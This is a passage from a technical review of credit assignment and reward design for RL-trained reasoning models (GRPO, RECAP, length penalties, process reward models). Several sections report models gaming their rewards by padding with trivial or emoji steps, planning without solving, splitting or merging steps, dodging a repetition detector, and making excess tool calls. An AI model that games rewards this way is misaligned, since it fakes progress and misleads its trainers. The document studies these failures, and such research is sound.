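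These results show that a method with an advantage per update can be at a large disadvantage once the sampling it requires is counted. The results do not directly contradict those of Kazemnejad and colleagues, who used nine continuations at every reasoning step, started from models already fine-tuned on the task, and made several updates per batch. They also compared time with PPO, which, unlike GRPO, has a critic to train.

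### Step credit without the uniform part

The main method adds the value difference to GRPO's advantage instead of replacing it, so filler in a correct response still gets the same uniform credit as under plain GRPO. The restatement in the four-value example, for instance, would get +1.53 + 0. A gain over plain GRPO therefore shows the benefit of extra information about useful and harmful steps, not of removing the credit for filler.

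A small pilot by Singh and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of that uniform credit. Using three random seeds, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on value differences alone, as VinePPO does. Accuracy at the end of the token budget was 25.8%, compared with 26.0% when they added the same differences to GRPO's advantage. When they used each batch for four updates instead of one, both versions reached 33.7%.

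In those runs, removing the credit that filler shared with the rest of the response did not visibly change accuracy. The pilot was too small to rule out an effect of about two points, and without the extra updates per batch, the models had made only about 50 updates. The pilot also removed the shared credit from every other step, so harm from removing it from useful steps could have offset a benefit from removing it from filler.

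### A cheap critic and a shorter response

Singh and colleagues also tested a critic that needs no continuations. It predicts success from the model's internal activations using a linear formula, which is refit every round on earlier rollouts. Its mean squared error was 0.057, compared with 0.010 for four sampled continuations. Predicting the average value for every prefix would have given 0.076, so the critic explained only about a quarter of the variation.

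Adding the change in predicted value to GRPO's advantage lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is within chance variation. Adding the final reward minus the predicted value, as at λ = 1, raised accuracy by 0.7 points, but only at the last evaluation. Running and fitting the critic lengthened training by almost a quarter, and at equal training time both versions were slightly less accurate than GRPO.

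The version based on changes in value also shortened responses by 16% on the Qwen3 models and 3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on the Qwen3 models was practically the same as with GRPO, so some of the text in the longer responses was evidently unnecessary.

The 768-token limit on responses is a more likely explanation for the shorter outputs than step credit removing filler, since zero credit does not train a model to write less. A long response could be cut off before its answer, and a critic that predicted lower success as the text ran on would give late steps negative credit. Errors in the critic could have had the same effect. The experiment did not separate these possibilities.

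### Shuffled credit

If step credit contains real information about which steps matter, assigning the same amounts to the wrong steps should make it useless. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the credits among the segments of each response. They compared the updates from the real and shuffled credits with a separate estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy, using only the part of each update that reweighting whole responses could not produce. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the real credits scored 0.84 and the shuffled ones −0.01.

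The sampled values therefore identified steps that matter, which GRPO's uniform advantage cannot do, but training on them brought little benefit. In runs of 32 updates with a higher learning rate, adding the real credits at a low weight left accuracy within 3 points of plain GRPO's. At the highest weight tested, accuracy ended 12.4 points below GRPO's.

Shuffled credits did less damage than real ones at high weights. At the second-highest weight, where both versions used the same formula, the real credits did 7.4 points worse. As accuracy fell, the direction of the update still looked right, but the model's choices became much more random. Singh and colleagues suggest that training had pushed too hard on the estimated values.

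The formula in these runs also subtracted the average step credit within each response, so a filler step that left the value unchanged could get a penalty instead of zero credit. If the response in the four-value example succeeds, its value differences are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.2, which average 0.175. The restatement and the check would then each get −0.175 before scaling.

### How much uniform credit costs

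A gain of one or two points after the same number of updates suggests that uniform credit slows learning only slightly in this setting. The gradient efficiency of the segment-level update had suggested a larger gain, but Singh and colleagues found that forecasts based on efficiency overestimated accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points for all five kinds of step credit they checked. GRPO can also make more than ten updates with the compute needed for one update that samples four continuations per cut, and the extra updates average out the noise that uniform credit adds.

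Giving every token the same credit may do more harm in long reasoning. A response of 768 tokens has far fewer tokens that can be wrongly credited than one of ten thousand, and all the models in these experiments had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Wang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per training response, and their better critic beat GRPO by 6 to 7 points on the Qwen models. Differences in the critics and training recipes could also explain the larger gain, especially since the critic beat GRPO by less than one point on the Llama model.

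Accuracy is a poor measure of filler. A model could write twice as much filler and score the same, unless it ran into the length limit, so even a method that completely stopped filler from growing might not improve accuracy. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues counted useless steps, and Kazemnejad and colleagues did not track how the number changed during training.

A more direct test would compare models trained with GRPO and models trained with sampled value differences on saved prefixes, as proposed for the Qwen3 run. If the pushes on filler cancel under GRPO, the two groups should check about equally often on average, but the rate should vary less from run to run in the value-difference group.

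## Credit by what later steps use, and penalties on length

In *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a step a dead end if the final answer does not depend on it, either directly or through later steps. They counted dead ends in models trained with plain GRPO, with penalties on length, and with their own method, RECAP, which gives a step more credit if later steps use it.

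### Tracing an answer back through a response

RECAP splits each response into steps at blank lines. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then labels how each step depends on earlier ones, without seeing the correct answer. It can draw three kinds of link:

- Support: the later step needs the earlier one in order to be valid.
- Context: the earlier step provides useful framing, but the later one would stand without it.
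- Restatement: the later step only repeats the earlier one.

Here is an invented five-step response to x² = 9, with labels that an annotator might give it.

| Step | Text | Links to earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find both square roots, then keep the positive one. | none |
| 2 | The square roots of 9 are 3 and −3. | none |
| 3 | So x is either 3 or −3. | restates 2 |
| 4 | x must be positive, so x = 3. | support from 2, context from 1 |
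| 5 | Check: 3 × 3 = 9. | support from 4 |
| Final answer | 3 | support from 4 |

The final answer starts with a responsibility of 1. Working backwards, each step shares its responsibility among the steps it depends on:

responsibility of step i = sum, over the later steps j that use i, of (weight of the link from i to j / total weight of the links into j) × responsibility of j

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a support link has a weight of 1, a context link 0.5 and a restatement link 0. Step 4 receives the full credit of 1 from the final answer and divides it between steps 2 and 1 in the ratio 1 to 0.5, so step 2 gets 0.67 and step 1 gets 0.33. Nothing uses the restatement or the check, so both get 0.

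The result is sensitive to the labels. If the annotator had linked step 4 to the restatement instead of to step 2, the restatement would have received the 0.67 and passed none of it back, and the step that found the roots would have received no credit.

### From responsibility to advantage

A wrong step can support everything that follows it, so RECAP also measures progress towards the right answer. After each step, it computes the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer. The change caused by a step is Δ. In a response with a positive advantage,

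score = responsibility × e^(αΔ)

where α is 0.5 for this model. When the advantage is negative, the sign of Δ flips, which protects steps that made progress. Dividing each score by the response's average score, weighted by tokens, gives w, and then

step advantage = [(1 − β) + βw] × GRPO advantage

with β = 0.3.

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 25% at the start and after step 1, 50% after steps 2 and 3, and 100% after steps 4 and 5. Each doubling makes Δ equal to ln 2, or 0.69, which multiplies the score by √2. If the steps are equally long and the GRPO advantage is +1, the calculation gives:

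| Step | Responsibility | Δ | Score | w | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.62 | +0.89 |
| 2. Both roots | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.75 | +1.23 |
| 3. Restatement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.70 |
| 4. Positive root | 1 | 0.69 | 1.41 | 2.63 | +1.49 |
| 5. Check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.70 |

The restatement and the check still receive 70% of the original advantage. PROOF-R1, a stricter method related to RECAP, gives unused steps no outcome credit. Zhang, Mao and colleagues designed it in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) for logic problems in which the model states what each step depends on, so the program can trace the proof without an annotator.

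A positive advantage of 0.70 can still make a check rarer if the alternative has a larger advantage. Suppose that after finding x = 3, the model checks half the time and otherwise goes straight to the answer, and is right either way. If the check gets 0.7 and the direct answer gets 1.1, the average update toward checking is 0.25 × (0.7 − 1.1) = −0.1 times the step size. Under plain GRPO it would be zero. RECAP therefore creates a preference for stopping, as dynamic rollout editing does more directly. In failed responses the preference reverses, because RECAP penalizes unused steps less than the others.

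### Useless steps under plain GRPO

Zhou and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 2,000 mathematics problems for 60 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a conventional model, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had been trained to imitate R1 and already wrote long reasoning. The simple length penalty in the table gives longer responses a lower reward.

| Training | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: MATH-500 | R1 imitation: GSM8K | R1 imitation: MATH-500 |
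|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1%, 1,253 tokens | 44.6%, 1,684 | 87.4%, 463 | 84.7%, 2,488 |
| GRPO | 84.4%, 354 | 72.2%, 641 | 90.1%, 518 | 82.3%, 1,347 |
| Simple length penalty | 82.2%, 308 | 70.2%, 534 | 87.7%, 447 | 80.4%, 1,681 |
| RECAP | 87.7%, 246 | 74.2%, 524 | 92.1%, 599 | 87.4%, 1,513 |

GSM8K consists of school word problems. On the Qwen model, RECAP was more accurate than GRPO and used fewer tokens on these two tests and on two years of AIME. On the R1 imitation, it was 2 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate than GRPO but used slightly more tokens.

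The most relevant result for hitchhiking is that plain GRPO, with no reward for brevity, shortened the Qwen model's average GSM8K response by 72%. Three language models then labelled the steps in responses from all four tests, and the ranges below come from their labels.

| Training (Qwen) | Steps per response | Dead-end steps | Tokens in dead-end steps | Responses with some unused work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
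| None | 12.7 | 24–29% | 22–26% | 43% |
| GRPO | 9.3 | 20–25% | 11–17% | 72–78% |
| Simple length penalty | 7.5 | 10–14% | 6–10% | 38–40% |
| RECAP | 4.3 | 5–6% | 3–4% | 11–16% |

Under GRPO, dead-end steps fell from roughly three per response to roughly two, even though each one in a successful response received the same advantage as the step that solved the problem. If appearing alongside correct answers were enough to make useless steps more common, their number should have risen in this run.

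Two features of the experiment make that evidence harder to interpret. The loss used length normalisation, which discourages filler in correct responses. The counts also include failed responses, which were far more common before training, so part of the decline may come from the model failing less often.

The last column of the table shows the opposite trend. After GRPO, about three quarters of responses contained some work that led nowhere, up from 43%. Much of this work consisted of isolated steps, which have no links to any other step or to the answer. The share of responses with at least one isolated step rose from 26–38% to 60–75%. These steps were about half as long as the average step. One explanation is that a minority of responses rambled at length before training, while most contained a short, unused line afterwards.

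Such a line may plausibly have been reinforced only because it appeared alongside correct answers, but it could also come from random drift in a single training run or spillover from places where a similar line was useful. Tracking these lines at fixed prefixes would help separate the explanations, but Zhou and colleagues did not do this.

### A dead end is not always filler

Later steps do not use a check that finds nothing to correct, even if the habit of checking raises accuracy overall. A step that supports the answer can still be filler if it did not change the chance of success.

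The text may also fail to show which earlier steps the model uses. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) distinguishes the earlier steps that a step logically needs from those that affect the model's prediction of it. These can differ, so a line that no later step cites may still influence the answer.

The labels contain errors. Haiku agreed with the consensus of three stronger models on 77% of possible links. It was fairly good at finding support links, scoring 83 on a 100-point measure that penalizes both missed and spurious links, but poor at finding context links, scoring 35.

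Splitting responses at blank lines adds another problem, because a useless sentence shares the credit of a useful one in the same paragraph. Across the full tests, RECAP's responses had about half as many steps as GRPO's but, by a weighted average of the reported lengths, only about a quarter fewer tokens. Its paragraphs were therefore longer, so useless sentences had more chance of going uncounted. During training, though, the number of equations per response fell by about as much as the number of tokens, so the model was doing less work rather than describing the same work in fewer words.

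### Giving the credit to the wrong steps

To test whether the links mattered, Zhou and colleagues repeated RECAP on the Qwen model with the responsibility scores shuffled among the steps of each response, and again with random scores. The averages below are weighted by the number of problems in each test. The GRPO average was calculated the same way from the results reported for each test.

| Credit | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
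|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.0% | 466 |
| RECAP | 81.9% | 352 |
| RECAP without responsibility | 78.3% | 459 |
| RECAP without the change in answer likelihood | 81.3% | 370 |
| RECAP with shuffled responsibility | 79.1% | 340 |
| RECAP with random responsibility | 78.5% | 343 |

Shuffling eliminated the gain in accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that the links matter. But responses stayed short. The model trained with credit on the wrong steps gave slightly shorter responses than the one trained with credit on the right steps, and its responses were about a quarter shorter than those of the model trained with GRPO. So the shorter responses do not show that RECAP identified and removed useless steps. It is unclear why arbitrary credit shortened responses. Ordinary variation between runs could be part of the reason, since the training used one random seed.

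The accuracy gain is also sensitive to the value of α. In a separate comparison of annotators, the researchers ran RECAP with α at 1 instead of 0.5 and left the other settings unchanged. Its weighted average was 79.5% with 342 tokens, practically the same as with shuffled credit.

A search over β tests the effect of shared credit more directly. At β = 0, RECAP reduces to GRPO, and at β = 1, unused steps get no credit. Accuracy on 510 validation problems was 44.9% at β = 0, 48.2% at 0.3 and 44.3% at 1. Removing all the credit that unused steps shared with the rest of the response therefore did not improve accuracy over GRPO. However, setting β to 1 also changed the credit of every useful step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing credit from filler.

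RECAP also took longer to train than GRPO on the Qwen model (8.5 hours against 5), and GRPO did not get the extra time in the comparison.

### Masking tokens instead of linking steps

No annotator is needed if the training program can measure the influence of tokens directly. Li and colleagues' January 2026 method, outcome-grounded advantage reshaping, does this by blanking out tokens. The most influential tokens can get up to three times the normal weight, before a final rescaling that keeps the total unchanged.

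The researchers tested the method's ranking of tokens by swapping a token for the model's second choice and letting the model finish from there. Some swaps turned a right answer into a wrong one. Masking ranked more of these decisive tokens near the top than entropy did.

Masking probably underrates repeated content. In the five-step response, steps 2 and 3 both state the roots, so masking a 3 in one leaves it readable in the other, and both can look unimportant. Masking also made training 4.2 times as slow per token as GRPO. A gradient-based version was 1.4 times as slow as GRPO and averaged only half a point less than masking.

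The control with random weights did about as well as plain GRPO, as the averaging argument predicts. A weight that doesn't depend on the token scales its upward and downward updates alike, so useful tokens are still reinforced on average and the updates to useless ones still cancel. RECAP's random control was also close to GRPO in accuracy. Neither result suggests that uniform credit does much harm by itself. The gains over GRPO came from extra information about which tokens or steps matter, and that information can help whether or not filler was spreading.

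### What a penalty on length adds

Zero credit is not a penalty, so step credit alone gives a model no reason to drop a harmless check. A penalty on total length does. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, describe the standard form, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct response of L tokens earns

reward = 1 − γL

Suppose γ is 0.001, and a model that has solved x² = 9 can either stop at 100 tokens or check again and stop at 200. The rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, respectively. If the model does each half the time, the average push on checking is the step size times 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.9), or −0.025 times the step size. The penalty works without identifying which text is useless, because useless text adds tokens without making a correct answer more likely. This probably explains why the simple penalty roughly halved the share of dead-end steps relative to GRPO in Zhou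 and colleagues' experiment.

It also acts on problems that the model always solves, where plain GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. Its effect there is strong because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group split evenly between rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the advantages are +1 and −1, and they would still be +1 and −1 if γ were a hundred times smaller.

*Leash* (2025) describes a penalty whose strength adjusts during training instead of being set by a fixed γ. The penalty applies only to responses over a target length. On two models, it cut tokens by about 60% on average while preserving accuracy.

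### When the penalty cuts useful work

A length penalty discourages even steps that improve accuracy if the penalty for their extra tokens outweighs the gain. Suppose γ is 0.0005, and a check raises the chance of success from 90% to 92% but lengthens the response from 500 tokens to 600. The expected reward falls from 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 to 0.92 × 0.7 = 0.644, so training discourages the check.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, argue that length penalties can discourage correct reasoning because of the way GRPO compares responses. In their example, three of six responses are correct, and the penalty reduces their rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The longest correct response then scores below the group's average, and its advantage drops from 1 to −0.17. Training therefore makes every step in that response less likely, including the steps that found the answer.

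However, a negative advantage in one response does not determine whether a step is reinforced on average, just as a positive one did not for filler. The wrong responses have even lower advantages, about −0.77, so a step that turns wrong answers into long right ones is still reinforced on average. The more basic problem is that the long right answer's reward is closer to a wrong answer's than to the shortest right answer's.

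The same reversal of sign occurred in a real training run. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) reports that a length reward began to penalize correct solutions for being long once more than two thirds of a group were correct, and that a one-line limit fixed the problem.

In Peng and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a plain length penalty cut one 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses from 1,683 tokens to 421 and its accuracy from 81.2% to 76.1%. A second model's responses fell from 1,700 tokens to 224, and its accuracy from 86.9% to 77.2%. On MATH-500, both models lost only about a point of accuracy. The largest losses were thus on the easiest test, although Peng and colleagues warn that a fixed penalty suppresses necessary reasoning on hard problems. The reason may be that groups where every answer is correct still produce full-strength advantages, which keep rewarding brevity until the model starts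 to fail.

Their remedy, DDCA, compares a correct response's length only with that of other correct responses, and weakens the penalty on problems the model often fails. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on the R1 imitation, DDCA and LEASH (from *Leash*) both scored about 88% on MATH-500, against 80.4% for the simple penalty and 87.4% for RECAP. Gentler penalties like these protect accuracy partly by shortening responses less. Both methods used over 1,900 tokens per response, compared with 1,513 for RECAP, and on the Qwen model they produced slightly longer responses than plain GRPO on the two easier tests.

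### Charging the excess to particular steps

SWAP combines a length penalty with step credit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, take the median length of the correct responses in a group as the target and compute

penalty = λ × (length − target) / target

for any correct response that exceeds it. With λ = 1, a response of 6,000 tokens with a target of 4,000 has a penalty of 0.5. SWAP divides this among steps of about 350 tokens, charging more to those that did less to raise the log-probability of the correct answer. Each token's credit also includes the rewards and penalties of all later steps, so a token that starts a useless detour pays for the whole of it.

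Comparing variants trained from a 1.5-billion-parameter imitation of R1 separates the effect of step credit from that of the length penalty. The figures are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Penalty on the whole response, no step credit | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Step credit, no penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Step credit, penalty spread evenly over steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
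| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Adding the targeted penalty to step credit removed a further 39% of the tokens without lowering accuracy, so a large part of the text that step credit left was unnecessary. The penalty on the whole response shortened it more than step credit did but lost most of the accuracy gain. The comparison of even and targeted penalties shows that the reduction in tokens depends on where the penalty is applied, which RECAP's shuffled credit did not show.

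Measuring progress step by step can still undervalue useful steps. A step that sets up a later deduction may not raise the probability of the answer until the model makes that deduction, so SWAP would penalise the step as if it were filler. The method in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* carries a similar risk, because it penalises low-confidence passages once a response exceeds its budget, and one of those passages may catch a mistake. One version shortened an 8-billion-parameter model's responses from 6,252 tokens to 1,476 with no loss of accuracy, but on a 1.5-billion-parameter model accuracy fell from 59.6% to 56.1%.

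The researchers gave SWAP's step signal a weight of 0.3 relative to the outcome reward. At weights above about 0.4, responses kept getting shorter, but accuracy on the AIME problems fell sharply.

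## Process rewards that pay for extra steps

Scoring individual steps can also make responses longer. A process reward is a reward for one reasoning step, separate from the reward for the final answer. If training adds these rewards up, every extra step that scores well raises the total, even if the step is useless and the final answer is wrong.

### How a step earns its score

The scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a language model that reads a problem and a partial solution and estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely the latest step is to be correct. Developers train it as a classifier on example steps labeled correct or incorrect. The labels come from people or, more cheaply, from continuations sampled after each step.

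In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (October 2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues used the method that takes less compute. They sampled eight continuations after each step and labelled the step correct if at least one reached the right answer. This label is a poor measure of what the step contributed. If the chance of success is 30% both before and after a restatement, the change in prefix value is zero, but at least one of the eight continuations will succeed 94% of the time, so the restatement will nearly always be labelled correct.

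The simplest way to use the scores is to add them to the outcome reward:

return = outcome reward + α × (score of step 1 + score of step 2 + … + score of the last step)

where α sets how much the scores count. Suppose α is 1, a right answer earns 1, and each correct step scores 0.9. A five-step solution collects 4.5 from its steps. A response with twenty trivial steps, such as "9 is a whole number" and "3 is less than 9", collects 18. The gap of 13.5 dwarfs the 1 for a correct answer. Gao and colleagues made a correct answer worth 5, but even then a correct five-step solution would earn 9.5 and a wrong answer with twenty trivial steps 18.

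### A model that stopped solving problems

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with PPO and this summed reward. Response length and the number of steps both rose sharply. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence beginning 1, 3, 9, 15, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Solve", which scored 0.93. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The PRM rated these steps poorly, but even a low positive score adds to the total, and the return reached 146.42.

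The extra step itself changes the reward, so this is not hitchhiking. Suppose the model has solved x² = 9 and is equally likely to write one trivial step or answer immediately. The trivial step adds 0.9 to the return, so the average push towards it is 0.25 × 0.9 times the learning rate, or about 0.23 times the learning rate. With an outcome reward alone, the average push would be zero.

When a process reward gives credit for extra steps, a filler step earns reward even if the final answer is wrong. Training then reinforces it as it would any useful step.

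### Clipping the scores, or paying the difference

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. One of them, clipping, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0, so the total is 0 for five such steps or for twenty. An emoji that scores 0.2 gets −0.6. With a threshold of 0.95, each step that scores 0.9 would get −0.05, so the total would be −0.25 for five steps and −1 for twenty, whether or not the solution needed them.

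The other remedy, which they call Delta, pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets only the outcome reward. If the first four steps of a five-step response score s₁ to s₄, the total is

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + (s₃ − s₄) + s₄ = s₁

The sum telescopes, meaning that every score cancels except the first. If every score is 0.9, the five-step solution receives 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. The twenty-step response receives eighteen zeros, then 0.9, then 0, which also adds up to 0.9, so padding no longer raises the total.

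The update can still favour padding. When PPO updates a choice, it counts only the rewards that come afterwards. Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta, with α at 1, the return counted from any step before the last is that step's own score plus the outcome reward. A model that adds a trivial step after solving x² = 9 therefore gets 0.9 more credit for that choice than if it had answered immediately. The matching loss of 0.9 falls on the previous step, which the model has already written. Delta limits the damage because each extra step earns credit only for itself, whereas under the plain sum the first of fifteen extra steps would get credit for all fifteen.

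Applying the clip first closes this gap because clipped scores are never above zero, so taking one more step can't increase the reward above that for answering immediately.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and summed scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.7% |
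| Correct answers, clipping and Delta | 31.4% |

The result for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell in later passes. The combination did best, but it beat rewarding correct answers alone by less than a point. On six models, it raised the accuracy of sampled answers to MATH problems by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The remedies clearly removed the harm, but using a PRM helped only a little.

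More familiar remedies did worse in a test on artificially padded solutions. Gao and colleagues tried either dividing the scores by the number of steps or subtracting a penalty for each step. When they repeated a solution's last sentence often enough, both rules gave the padded version a higher return than the original.

### Replacing the sum with the minimum

A chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step, so another remedy is to replace the sum of the step scores with the lowest score in the response, as Cheng, Qiao and colleagues did in *Stop Summation* (April 2025). Steps up to and including the worst one receive that score as their return, and later steps receive zero. An extra step can lower the minimum but can't raise it, so a response whose steps all score 0.9 gets 0.9 whether it has five steps or twenty.

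Researchers trained a process reward model (PRM) on human labels and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When the PRM's scores for each step of a response were summed, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The PRM had given its highest scores to planning, which contains few errors, so the model learned to plan without solving. In one response, it spent seven steps listing trigonometric identities to apply but never substituted a number.

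With the minimum, the same model scored 49.3%, slightly more than the 48.3% it scored when trained on correct answers alone. It scored 53.3% when a tenth of the problems also carried a reward for a correct answer.

The minimum eventually produced the opposite failure. Around step 270 of the run without correct-answer rewards, the model began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that a PRM scores each step without access to later steps, so its scores could not reflect that no solution followed. The minimum also favours responses with fewer steps. If each step, useful or not, had an independent 10% chance of a low score, a one-step response would avoid low scores 90% of the time, a five-step response 59% and a twenty-step response 12%.

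The baseline caused another failure. The researchers subtracted the group's average score per step from every step, so the total subtracted from a response grew with its number of steps, not its number of words. The model stopped leaving the blank lines that marked where steps ended and wrote the whole solution as one very long step.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a smooth approximation to the minimum, a weighted average that strongly favours low scores. This again slightly rewards padding. With their setting, a response with one step scored 0.5 and four scored 0.9 would get about 0.53, and a response with one step scored 0.5 and nineteen scored 0.9 would get about 0.60. Unlike the sum, the weighted average can never exceed the highest step score.

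One run by Cheng and colleagues comes closer to showing correct answers reinforcing filler. They doubled the process rewards and kept the correct-answer reward on only a tenth of the problems. For the first 360 training steps, the wrong responses were the longer and more repetitive ones, and training stayed stable. At step 361, highly repetitive responses with correct answers appeared, and by step 365 accuracy had collapsed. Cheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the positive reward that these responses received. But giving them zero reward instead hardly helped, because the model switched to forms of repetition that the detector missed. The PRM didn't penalise repetition either, so we can't tell from this run how much of the effect came from rewarding correct answers and how much from rewarding steps.

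### Splitting steps and merging them

A reward that depends on the share of correct steps looks safer than a sum, since a share can't exceed 1. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (December 2025), in *ScalePRM*, tested one on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their PRM writes a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution, and the reward was

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × (1 if the overall verdict is correct, otherwise 0)

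Padding can still raise the reward by lowering the share of steps that are wrong. With one wrong step out of five, the first term is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the model splits the four sound steps into nineteen, the term rises to 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. A response with no wrong steps gains nothing from splitting. When every response gets the same overall verdict, GRPO's rescaling can turn even this 0.06 gap into full-sized advantages.

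The model learned to split its solutions into more steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, spreading simple additions over several steps. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

Another of the four divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the model responded by putting entire solutions into a single step. Division alone would give one correct step and five correct steps the same total of 1, since each of the five earns 0.2. But the method also subtracts the average step reward from every step, so a five-step response has it subtracted five times. In a group with just these two responses, the six steps average 0.33, which leaves the single-step response with 0.67 and the five-step response with 1 − 5 × 0.33, or about −0.67.

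### Credit up to the first mistake

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) uses the location of the first mistake instead of step scores. A stronger model reads each wrong response and finds that mistake. Tokens from the mistake onward keep GRPO's negative advantage, while those before it get λ times the advantage of a correct response, where λ is between 0 and 1 in the experiments. Training then subtracts the group's average per-token advantage from each token's advantage.

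If λ is large, a model could earn credit by writing a long, safe introduction to a wrong answer. Han and colleagues give two conditions that together rule this out:

- A correct response always has a higher total advantage than a wrong one. This holds if λ is below the average length of correct responses divided by the maximum length, which was about 0.3 in their training.
- A wrong response can't raise its total advantage by extending its sound part. This requires λ to be at most b divided by the advantage of a correct response. Since b was about 0.05, λ has to be close to zero.

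They therefore set λ to 0. They also treat any response that hits the length limit as wrong from its first token, because otherwise an endless response without a mistake would count as entirely sound.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average accuracy in mathematics | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

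The jump in response length at λ = 1 fits the analysis, but the result at λ = 0.5 does not, because that setting breaks both conditions and yet its responses were no longer than those at λ = 0.

The conditions also concern a response's total advantage, whereas training acts on each choice. Suppose half the responses in a group are correct, so that GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1, and that the answer depends on one hard step, which the model gets right half the time. If the model attempts the step immediately, the step's tokens have an average advantage of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. If it writes a harmless sentence first, that sentence gets +1 when the response succeeds and 0 when it fails, because it comes before the mistake, so its average is 0.5. Subtracting b lowers both averages equally. The update therefore favours putting off the hard step, even at λ = 0.

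This is possible because the stronger model is told not to flag a step that is merely unnecessary or verbose, although it may flag repetition and gibberish. At λ = 0, responses were 18% longer than under GRPO. They were also four points more accurate, so some of the added text may well have been useful, but Han and colleagues did not count filler.

A reward that Rahman and colleagues call Selective Advantage has the same asymmetry. It cancels the blame for correct steps in failed responses and keeps their credit in successful ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, it led to even more splitting than rewarding the share of correct steps did. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the PRM, which missed more errors as solutions got longer.

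The table shows how each form treats one more useless step that the judge accepts as correct.

| Form of reward | Effect on the useless step |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only | Neutral on average |
| Sum of scores | Pays its full score |
| Clipped scores, with or without Delta | Neutral above the threshold, charges below it |
| Delta alone | Neutral in total, but the update still pays for the step |
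| Exact minimum | Neutral, or charges if its score is the lowest |
| Share of correct steps | Pays if another step is wrong, otherwise neutral |
| Positive average subtracted from every step | Charges for the step break |
| Credit up to the first mistake | Pays if the step postpones a risky one |

### Judges that prefer more work

A bounded formula doesn't help if the judge gives higher scores to unnecessary work. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to criticise pairs of responses and rewarded them for matching human criticisms. When the reward measured only how many of the human points a model covered, the model produced far too many criticisms, because extra ones weren't penalised. A measure that also penalised unmatched points worked better, but over longer training the model began repeating identical criticisms. The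 process reward rose while the model's choices between responses got worse. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

Zhao, Cao and Hu (October 2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found a similar problem in an agent that edits film trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO and added a process reward, using another language model to score every turn. They compared each turn's score with those of the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task, rather than summing the scores, so adding a turn did not earn reward in itself. But the scoring model rewarded looking at footage and reasoning about it, and the agent learned to keep gathering evidence.

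| Training | Overall score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| With process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| With process reward, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

When the process reward had a fixed weight, many attempts ended before the agent delivered anything. Redundant calls did more harm than filler because they used up the budget the agent needed to finish. The outcome reward alone would have discouraged these calls, but the process reward outweighed this effect until Zhao and colleagues phased it out between updates 20 and 30 of 50. The agent trained with this phase-out still made nearly twice as many calls as the one trained on outcomes alone. Some of the extra calls were probably useful, since its largest gain came on the longest editing task, but the agent may have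 made others only because they had been rewarded earlier in training.
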